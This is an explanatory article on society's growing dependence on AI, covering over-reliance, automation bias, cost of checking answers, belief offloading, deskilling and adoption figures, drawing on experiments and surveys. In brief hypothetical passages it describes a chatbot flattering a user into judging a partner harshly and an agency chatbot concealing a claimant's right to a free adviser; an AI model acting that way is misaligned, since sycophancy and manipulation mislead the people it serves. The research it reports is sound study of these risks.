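# Long-term societal dependence on AI: misinformation, manipulation and over-reliance on automated decisions

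## What dependence on AI means and how far it has gone

A person or institution depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when they can no longer do a task acceptably, or at acceptable cost, without an AI system. Psychologists and engineers studied people's reliance on machines long before chatbots existed. It became a public issue after 2022, when chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text, came into general use. People now ask these systems for facts, advice and drafts, and officials and firms use them to prepare decisions about other people. The suspected harms include unchecked errors, fading skills, false beliefs, manipulation and narrower public knowledge. The evidence for these harms is uneven, and there is also good evidence of benefits.

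### From use to dependence

A benefits officer might have to decide a disability support claim with a sixty-page file of medical letters, pay slips and forms. An AI tool condenses the file to one page. The officer reads there that the claimant works twenty hours a week, and refuses the claim.

The officer's opening of the summary was *use*, and acting on it was *reliance*. If the pay slips dated from before the claimant fell ill, the summary was wrong and the refusal was *over-reliance*, which means accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuited to the task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, a behaviour, from trust, a state of mind. The officer may distrust the tool and follow it anyway because forty more files are waiting. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion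 over contrary evidence or to miss what the system did not flag, is one of several possible causes of over-reliance.

*Dependence* takes longer to develop. Three years on, the agency sets its daily targets assuming that every file comes with a summary, and its newer officers have never worked through a full file. The agency is dependent on the tool if a week-long outage would make the backlog unmanageable or the decisions poor, but only a heavy user if officers could still decide claims properly, somewhat more slowly.

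Over-reliance and dependence can occur separately. A new officer can over-rely on a tool on the first morning, and an agency can depend completely on a tool that is never wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a similar line between over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a single instance, and "overdependence", a habit of letting software replace one's own judgment and learning. Someone with this habit may still be able to work unaided. The habit matters because cognitive offloading, handing mental work such as remembering or judging to an outside aid, can take away practice. Deskilling occurs when a skill fades or never forms for lack of that practice.

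The same claim illustrates other terms. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes, or that an official makes mainly by following software, so the refusal counts as one even though an officer signed it. The false statement about working hours is *misinformation*, which is false or misleading content, whatever its author's purpose. A medical letter forged to mislead the agency would be *disinformation*, which is intended to deceive. The agency's chatbot might also talk the claimant out of an appeal. *Persuasion* is changing someone's mind through any communication, such as an accurate account of how few appeals succeed. If the chatbot concealed the claimant's right to a free adviser, that would be *manipulation*, which bypasses or exploits a person's judgment.

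*Technical risk* is harm from faults or unwanted behaviour that engineers could, in principle, find by testing the AI system. For example, they could run the summary tool on a thousand files with known contents and discover that it misreads old pay slips. They could not learn from that test whether officers still open the files.

### Person, institution and society

Dependence can arise in a single person, in an institution or across a society. Ibrahim and colleagues sort the possible effects by level and by time, with examples from healthcare and personal advice:

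| Level | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A doctor follows an incorrect AI diagnosis | Health professionals lose diagnostic ability |
| Institution | A hospital introduces AI diagnosis without adequate checks | Departments rebuild their workflows around AI and reduce human oversight |
| Society | Communities take similar AI-generated advice, so their decisions converge | People come to expect an algorithm to validate personal choices |

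The entries illustrate what could happen, but the paper does not estimate how often it does. They still help show why the levels need separate treatment. A person who has lost a skill can practise it again. An institution may be dependent even though each of its employees could do the work by hand, because it no longer has enough of them or has promised results sooner than they could deliver. Many institutions across a society may buy the same system, and a single fault would then affect them all. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of financial markets, where several trading systems could misread one piece of AI-generated news in the same way and set off a sudden crash.

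### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments on reliance follow what psychologists call the judge-advisor framework. A participant (the "judge") answers a question, sees advice from an AI system, and gives a final answer. The crudest measure is how often the final answer agrees with the advice. Agreement overstates reliance, since people often agree with advice because they already thought the same. Some researchers therefore count how often participants abandon their first answer for the AI's. For numerical answers they can calculate the weight of advice:

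$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice they receive, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it outright. If an officer first estimates that a claimant works 10 hours a week, sees an AI estimate of 20 and settles on 18, the weight of advice is 0.8.

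These numbers don't measure whether the reliance was wise. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so researchers have to examine both cases. In a hypothetical example, an AI tool summarizes 100 claims and gets 90 right, while an officer working alone would get 80 right. An officer who accepts every summary makes 10 errors, all from over-reliance. A warier colleague corrects 6 of the 10 wrong summaries but also rejects 12 of the 90 right ones and decides those claims wrongly. The colleague over-relies less but makes 16 errors. A study that reported only over-reliance would rank the colleague higher despite the additional errors. Some researchers therefore skip measures of reliance and test whether a person working with AI outperforms the person alone.

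Conversations with an LLM don't fit the framework well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a long exchange has no single moment of acceptance, that an answer can be partly right, and that advice about a career or a relationship has no agreed correct answer. They propose tracking how much of the AI's text people keep, planting errors to see who notices, and checking days or weeks later whether users achieved what they wanted. For open-ended tasks, they would define over-reliance as relying on the LLM and failing to get the desired result. This definition would wrongly include someone who followed sound advice but had bad luck.

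Research on this subject often uses *randomised experiments*, in which chance decides who works with the AI tool and who works without it. The two groups are then alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the tool. A plain comparison of users with non-users is less reliable, because people who choose AI may already differ in skill or workload.

A *standard deviation (SD) effect* lets readers compare studies that use different scales. Researchers divide the difference between the groups by the typical spread of the outcome. If test scores typically spread by 10 points and the AI group scores 5 points lower, the effect is −0.5 SD. In a group of 100, that would move an average person from the middle to roughly 31st from the bottom.

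There is less data from outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs label each of 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and counted an incident as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The number of such incidents rose as AI spread between 2015 and 2025, and they made up a sustained share of the total. But the database omits cases where reliance went well and errors that nobody noticed, so it cannot show how often reliance goes wrong. The paper acknowledges that empirical evidence of harm is limited and attributes this partly to poor measurement. That is plausible, but poor measurement could be hiding either a small problem or a large one.

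### How many people and firms use AI

AI use, at least, is well documented. In September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% a quarter earlier. The rate was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. Microsoft's measure covers selected websites and apps but omits AI features inside other software, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) explains. It therefore misses people who use AI only through an office program or an employer's system, as the benefits officer might well do.

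Most US employees still don't use AI regularly at work. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Headlines about "half of workers" rely on the last figure, which includes people who used AI only a few times in the year. In the technology sector, 44% used AI daily. People also use AI privately, including for more personal matters. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and 13% used them for news.

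Estimates of the share of businesses using AI range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten, mainly because they count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of US firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports from the same survey that the share had reached 24.6% by early October. Most US firms are very small, which lowers the overall share. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the Bureau's data that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by October.

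Other sources measure different populations. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, attributes a matching figure of 55.9% to the payments company Ramp, which counts purchases within its own sample of businesses. Benaich also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation; more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

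Question wording matters nearly as much. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from the use of AI "in producing goods or services" to its use in any business function. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that measured adoption jumped from about 10% to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", noting that the term was formerly AI. Comparisons across either date need care.

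These figures measure how many people and firms use AI, and they support only the modest conclusion that use has been widespread but, in most firms, shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, in Census data from the winter of 2025–26, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. In the same data, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. This suggests that few had dismissed the people who could take the work back, though it does not show that those people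 have kept their skills.

Use also seems to deepen with time. Sarah Friar of OpenAI writes in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that pattern, and the figures would overstate the increase if they left out people who had quit.

Records of how much people use AI, however complete, do not measure how much they depend on it. A programmer may work with AI all day and be able to manage without it, while a shop owner who uses it once a month for a tax form may have no other way to complete the form. Measuring dependence requires taking the tool away and recording what happens to quality, time and cost, which adoption surveys do not do.

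### When relying on AI is reasonable

AI systems now make fewer mistakes than an unaided person on many well-defined tasks, and refusing their help on those tasks also does harm. In the invented example above, the officer who accepted every summary halved the number of wrong decisions, avoiding ten errors that would each have affected someone's income. Ibrahim and colleagues call refusing such help under-reliance and cite research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations.

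Dependence is not a harm in itself. Cities cannot function without electricity and piped water, and few residents could replace either. Many people have become slower at mental arithmetic because they use calculators, and they don't much regret it. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the calculator is a mild case because it is highly reliable, the lost skill is narrow, and a typical mistake does little harm. They argue that LLMs differ because they are not yet reliably correct across the subjects people ask about, and because the skills at stake, such as critical reasoning and writing, support many other activities.

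The reliability half of that argument weakens as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that better systems make the remaining errors more convincing and so harder to catch. This may be true without making people worse off. If a tool errs in 10 cases out of 100 and its users catch half, 5 errors get through. If a better tool errs in 1 case out of 100 and nobody catches it, only 1 gets through. The better tool does more harm only if its rare errors are much more serious, or if they affect the same group of people every time. The worry about broad skills depends on whether those skills decline with AI use, not on today's error rate.

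Two conditions that make dependence on AI dangerous are undetected errors and the loss of any fallback. People notice a power cut, but a claimant wrongly refused benefits may assume that the rules were against them, and an agency that never audits its refusals will keep making the same mistake. Hospitals depend on electricity but keep generators. The benefits agency would similarly need officers who still practise deciding claims from the full files, and enough of them to cover an outage. Without them, the agency must keep using the tool even after discovering that it is faulty, which is a form of lock-in.

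The remaining condition concerns whoever controls the system. A supplier or a minister could have the summary tool adjusted to put grounds for refusal first and medical evidence last, and the change would affect every claim in the country on the same day. Every sentence in the summaries might still be accurate. Officers who read the files would notice the slant, but those who read only the summaries would have nothing to compare them with.

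## Why people accept AI answers without checking them

A benefits officer who has read the one-page summary can still open the sixty-page file behind it. The officer usually forms an impression of how believable the summary is, decides whether to look further, and then accepts or rejects it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on this sequence and separates three things that studies often treat as one: scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Any of them can occur without the others. The officer may doubt the summary and use it anyway, or check it against the file and overlook the date on the pay slips.

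Little about an AI answer prompts people to doubt it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people in ordinary cooperative conversation rarely stop to assess whether a statement is true, and that someone using a company's chatbot is usually trying to finish a task. People also judge answers by their fluency, although false answers from an LLM can read as smoothly and confidently as true ones. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), one participant judged ChatGPT's answers by how well it explained them, and thought one explanation good enough to hand in as homework. Past accuracy is a better guide, but only if the user found out about past errors. For example, an officer who has never compared an AI summary with the file it was based on remembers only summaries that seemed fine.

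Two kinds of error can follow. In an *error of commission*, the user acts on something wrong, as when the officer refuses a claim because the summary gives the wrong working hours. In an *error of omission*, the user fails to act because the system flagged nothing, as when the summary leaves out a letter about a second illness and the officer doesn't know to consider it. Omissions take longer to catch, because the officer can look up a stated figure in a minute but has to read the whole file to find a missing letter.

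### When a check is worth making

Skipping a check is often sensible. A user who weighs costs against benefits would check an answer when

$$p \times L \times d > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss if an error gets through, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, and *c* the cost of checking.

Suppose an undetected error costs $200, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check takes $5 worth of time. If the tool is wrong in 10% of answers, a check is worth 0.10 × $200 × 0.8 = $16, so the user checks. Of 100 answers, 10 are wrong and the checks catch 8, leaving about 2 errors. Then a better version of the tool cuts the error rate to 1%. A check is now worth only $1.60, so the user stops checking. The tool has also become so convenient that the user asks it for 2,000 answers, and all 20 errors get through.

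The user's choice is reasonable here, since one answer in 100 is now wrong and undetected, against two in 100 before, and the user saves $5 each time. Undetected errors grew tenfold because the number of answers grew twentyfold. But the user has also stopped collecting evidence about *p*. In this example, checking is worth its cost whenever the error rate is above about 3%. If an update or an unfamiliar type of file pushed the rate back up to 10%, a user who no longer checks would probably not notice.

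When users decide whether to check an answer, they ignore losses that fall on other people. Suppose the claimant bears $180 of the $200 loss and the officer, who has to redo the file, bears only $20. With the older tool, a check is worth $16 to the two of them together but only $1.60 to the officer, who therefore skips it.

### Automation bias before chatbots

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in 1996, and early research on it dealt largely with aircraft cockpits. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, which was an error of commission. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never shut down an engine because of such an alert and would only have reduced it to idle. Experienced air-traffic controllers made errors of omission in a 2005 simulation, where they worked with a device that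 warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the device failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they did the job by hand.

Which error dominates seems to depend on the task. Two aviation studies found more commission than omission, while another found omission rates of 55% and no commission errors. A second crew member in the cockpit made no difference to the bias, and teams were no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed. Making people accountable for accuracy did reduce the bias. Researchers found that people monitored a machine more closely when its reliability varied than when it was constant, and they called the inattention that follows a long run of reliable performance "learned carelessness". The checking rule would predict much the same, since a long run without errors lowers the user's estimate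 of *p*.

### Experiments with language models

Older results from single-purpose tools, such as a cockpit alert about one engine, did not settle how people would treat an LLM, which will answer questions on almost any subject and give reasons. To find out, researchers deliberately give people some wrong advice and compare how often they accept it with how often they accept correct advice.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,372 people. Participants attempted seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. (In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on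 some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer on others, each with a short rationale.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the wrong advice. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading work, where people keep reasoning about the work they hand over.

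The 79.8% figure makes the effect look larger than it was. The planted errors were the answers that spring to mind, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Some of the followers would have made the same mistake unaided. The difference in accuracy is a fairer measure:

| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, advice correct | 71.0% |
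| Chatbot available, advice wrong | 31.5% |

Wrong advice therefore lowered scores by about 14 percentage points, and correct advice raised them by about 25. The average of the last two rows is 51%, so people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time did slightly better overall than people with none. More worryingly, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and it did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers.

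In a second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without help, they solved 32.6% of the puzzles. Those who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% when its advice was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

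These puzzles required an answer, but outside the laboratory people can also say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how AI affects their willingness to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the LLM they used was nearly always wrong.

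In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 6%. In the second, where the researchers had prepared the wrong answers in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while confidence ratings rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

Putting money at stake helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for a correct answer, took 10 cents for a wrong one and charged nothing for declining, so answering made sense only for someone more likely to be right than wrong. Under these terms, participants with AI asked for advice somewhat less often and got 17% right, but they still declined only 2% of the questions. When the researchers repeated the stakes before every question, participants with AI declined 8%, compared with 41% among people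 without AI. People also rarely declined when the advice simply appeared on the screen, as AI summaries do above search results. Without money at stake, those who saw the advice declined 1% of the questions, while those who didn't see it declined 35%.

Sensible delegation may explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues rule it out because the advice was usually wrong. Participants did not know it was wrong. The researchers also found that stronger models from other companies frequently answered most of the questions correctly, though all failed on the hardest one. A person used to those models would have had some reason to expect a right answer. The experiments do show that people mostly stop saying "I don't know" when they are offered an answer, and that a small fine for mistakes does not change this.

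### What workers say about their own checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) is closer to most jobs than studies that use puzzles or film trivia. It reports a survey by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft of 319 knowledge workers (people who handle information for a living), all of whom used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 real tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each, which to most of them meant making sure the result was good enough.

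Workers reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. The odds that they reported it were roughly halved for each additional point, on a five-point scale, of confidence that the AI could do the task. The odds were about 30% higher for each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do it. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for confidence in the particular task.

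The reasons people gave for not thinking critically fit the checking rule closely:

| Reason | Workers who mentioned it | Term in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted the AI with the task | 83 | Low *p* |
| They could not judge the output, for instance for lack of knowledge | 58 | Low *d* |
| The task was trivial | 55 | Low *L* |
| They had no time | 44 | High *c* |
| Checking was not their job | 11 | Loss falls on others |

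A sales representative said they had little time to think about the AI's output because missing their daily quota could mean losing their job. A marketing writer left verification to "another part of the team". Neither described being misled by the AI. The writer's arrangement fails if the rest of the team assumes that the writer has already checked.

The survey relies on people's memories of their own thinking, and the pilots who shut down the engine show how far such accounts can differ from what people did. It also covers a single point in time, so it cannot establish whether confidence in AI reduces checking or whether people feel confident about tasks that need little checking. Workers reported that AI reduced their effort in 55% of tasks that involved evaluating something and 79% of those that involved organising or summarising information, but even this finding is ambiguous. Lee and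 colleagues suggest that people may have thought as much as before but with better support, handed the thinking to the AI, thought less, or confused critical thinking with effort in general.

The survey did not test anyone's skills at any point. In a news report on it, *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, Al-Sibai (2025) nevertheless told readers that trust in AI seemed to be "atrophying" critical thinking skills.

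### When an answer becomes a belief

The checking rule treats every answer as a separate decision, but some answers stay with the user and shape later decisions. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call it *belief offloading* when people leave part of forming or keeping a belief to an AI system. They apply the term when a person adopts a belief at least partly because of how the system presented it, reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so over time and in other situations.

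In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. Help with the wording is ordinary cognitive offloading. But the chatbot also says that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate, a remark that sycophancy makes more likely. The user concludes that the partner lacks respect, starts an argument on that basis, and interprets the partner's later behaviour the same way. The user never asked for a verdict on the partner, so there was no obvious moment to check one. An error in the original remark may have done little harm by itself, but every later decision that rests on it adds to *L*.

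Guingrich and colleagues distinguish belief offloading from delegation, in which a person asks the system to collect the arguments for and against a policy and then decides. The distinction is clear in principle but probably blurred in practice, since the choice and order of the arguments can strongly influence the decision. An obvious objection is that people have always taken beliefs from teachers, newspapers and friends without working them out from scratch. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system generates or frames a claim in a way the user would not have reached alone, rather than passing on a belief held elsewhere. But a good teacher also leads students to ideas they would not have reached alone, so this does not separate the cases very well. The three conditions for belief offloading also do not depend on whether the belief is true, so someone who learns from a chatbot that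 antibiotics do not work on viruses, and acts on it for years, would meet all of them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so how often harmful belief offloading happens remains unknown.

### When people reject good advice

Other research has found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice from software that they would accept from a person. People tend to forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's, and their trust in software drops sharply after the first failure they see and recovers slowly. They also resist software more when the question seems moral or personal, when the software decides instead of advising, and when the alternative is their own judgment or that of someone they know.

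Other experiments have found that people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human's, a pattern that Logg, Minson and Moore named "algorithm appreciation" in 2019. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the situations differ. Over-reliance appears when the question is hard, the answer sounds plausible and nobody reveals the errors. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, for example, did not learn which answers were wrong. Aversion appears when people have watched the system fail or have an alternative they trust. The benefits officer may accept every summary without checking it, then distrust the tool for a month after one embarrassing mistake.

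People who see an AI make errors can still accept its good advice. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, against 20.0% in the comparison group. They also accepted more of the correct advice, 92.2% against 87.6%. This suggests they were more selective, since general distrust would have made them accept less of the correct advice too. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot separate the two effects.

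Avoiding AI also had a drawback. Among participants without payment or feedback, those who consulted the chatbot at most once solved 47.6% of the puzzles on which it would have given the correct answer, while those who used it more solved 77.2%. On the puzzles where it was wrong, those who used it less did better, solving 41.9% compared with 26.8%. With a tool that is right half the time, the two groups' overall results are fairly close, but those who use it less fall further behind as its accuracy increases.

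### Remedies and what they cost

A general warning is the easiest remedy to provide, but it performs worst. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Such a notice applies equally to every answer, so it does not help people choose which ones to check. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, improving both error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task, although the evidence is still limited. Someone has to find those weaknesses first and update the description whenever the system changes.

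Explaining an AI system's answers can make people more likely to accept wrong ones. In the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI system that was right on half of them. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. They had picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones.

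| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement whether or not the answer was right. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. One exception was explanations that contradicted themselves. For example, one said that Brazil holds more than two-thirds of South America's population, then gave figures that made it about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Better models may well contradict themselves less, which would remove one of the few cues that users notice.

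Checking sources takes time. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants took an average of 1.39 minutes if they had links to sources and 0.89 minutes if they had none. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Even those who did got only 37.0% of the questions right when the AI was wrong, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the value of 0.8 for *d* in the invented example may be too high for ordinary users.

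The best design also depends on how accurate the system is. Sources alone protected people best against wrong answers, but adding an explanation led people to accept more of the correct ones. If the same rates held for a system that was right 95% of the time, people would answer about 77% of questions correctly with sources and an explanation, and 71% with sources alone.

*Displayed uncertainty* is meant to show people which answers need checking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that most designs use a numerical score or a phrase such as "I'm not sure but". It takes up a newer idea for fact-checking, which is to explain why the evidence leaves the model uncertain. Earlier work suggests that people find such explanations helpful and compelling, but they also found explanations of wrong answers compelling. Displayed uncertainty is useful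 only if it matches the real error rate. Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that matching an LLM's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

Checking only the answers that a tool marks as doubtful could save considerable money. If the tool that makes 20 errors in 2,000 answers marked 200 answers as doubtful, and 15 of the errors were in that group, the group's error rate would be 7.5%. Each check there would be worth $12 and cost $5. Checking all 200 would cost $1,000, catch 12 errors and save $2,400. The 5 errors in the unmarked answers would be harder to catch than before, because the absence of a mark would look like a guarantee.

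A stricter approach is to make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Lee and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as making users wait for the AI's output, and found that these reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did. Requiring users to record their own answer first has the same aim. An officer who has already noted the working hours from the pay slips will notice when the AI's summary gives a different figure. But the officer may also stick to a mistaken first answer and reject a correct summary.

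A forced step is costly mainly because it applies to every answer, including the correct ones. If each of the 2,000 answers required a $5 check, the user would spend $10,000 to catch 16 errors and save $3,200. If an undetected error cost $2,000 instead of $200, the same checks would save $32,000. A benefits agency might therefore let officers approve claims from the summary alone but require them to record their own reading of the file before refusing one, because a wrong refusal can cost the claimant months of income.

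## How skills fade when AI does the work

A rule that officers must read the whole file before refusing a claim protects claimants only if officers can still read a file well. An officer who decided claims by hand for ten years may be slow at it after three years of using AI summaries, and one who joined last spring may never have learned how. Both are cases of deskilling, which the agency has little reason to notice while the tool works.

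Long before LLMs existed, engineers worried that automation would erode people's skills. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft in which automatic controls did the routine work while a human operator watched them and took over if something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement deprives operators of practice in the skills they need when they take over.

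### The ironies of automation

An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. Bainbridge pointed out that fine control deteriorates without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching an automated system may be a novice again. Operators also usually have to take over because the process is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

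Knowledge also fades, since people recall most easily what they use often. In Bainbridge's account, operators develop a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing whether the action succeeded. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Early automated plants could rely on monitors who had once run the process by hand, but nobody could expect the next generation of operators to have the same skills.

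Automated systems are hard to monitor because even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the system because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator also cannot follow each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

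Some of this applies only weakly to LLMs. A benefits officer can spend an afternoon on a difficult file, while a reactor operator may have only seconds to act. But the points about practice, feedback and checking apply to office work with little change.

### How the loss builds up

An officer who reads only AI summaries first loses practice in comparing pay slips with medical dates, and loses useful feedback as well. If a tribunal overturns a decision the officer based on a summary, they learn only that the summary was wrong, whereas an officer who had decided unaided would learn which document they misread.

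Unaided work may also come to feel less worthwhile. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two possible reasons. People who are used to getting answers in seconds may start to feel that half an hour is too long to spend on an ordinary task, and so hand the next one to AI as well. They may also give up on problems they could have solved, because they have had fewer chances to find out what they can do alone. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

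Fading skill then makes checking less worthwhile. In the earlier example of a tool that was wrong in 10% of answers, a $5 check was worth $16. Suppose the officer loses skill, so that a check takes $15 worth of time and catches 30% of errors instead of 80%. If an undetected error still costs $200, the check is now worth 0.10 × $200 × 0.3 = $6, which is less than it costs, so the officer has good reason to stop checking. If the officer stops, undetected errors rise from 2 in every 100 answers to 10, even though the tool is as accurate as before. Checking would be worth its cost again only if the tool's error rate rose above 25%.

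To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after they start using AI. Most experiments instead compare learners who have AI with learners who don't, which tests whether AI stops people learning. A lower score among the AI users may therefore mean only that they missed some practice.

Using AI can also leave people's own skills unchanged. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who used AI to do data-science work. The consultants lost the extra ability when they no longer had the AI, and Wiles and colleagues compared the tool to an "exoskeleton". The consultants had not learned much, but the result doesn't suggest that their existing skills had declined.

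### Taking the AI away

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, progressing from sums like 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. One group worked alone, and the other had a chatbot, GPT-5, in a sidebar. The researchers had given the chatbot every problem and solution in advance, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They had told this group that the chatbot would be available for some of the problems. After the 12 problems, they removed it without warning and gave both groups the same three additional problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

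The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. These are the results for the final three problems, which everyone did without AI:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: earlier AI access | Solved: no AI | Skipped: earlier AI access | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
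| 2. Fractions, better controlled | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying. The cutoff removed 26% of the people working alone and only 3% of those with AI, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group.

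For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and based exclusions on the results. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, about 12% and 13%. The people without AI also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and was removed before the final problems. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average person in a group of 100 from the middle to about 42nd from the bottom. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant, so the evidence that people solved fewer problems is firmer than the evidence that they gave up more.

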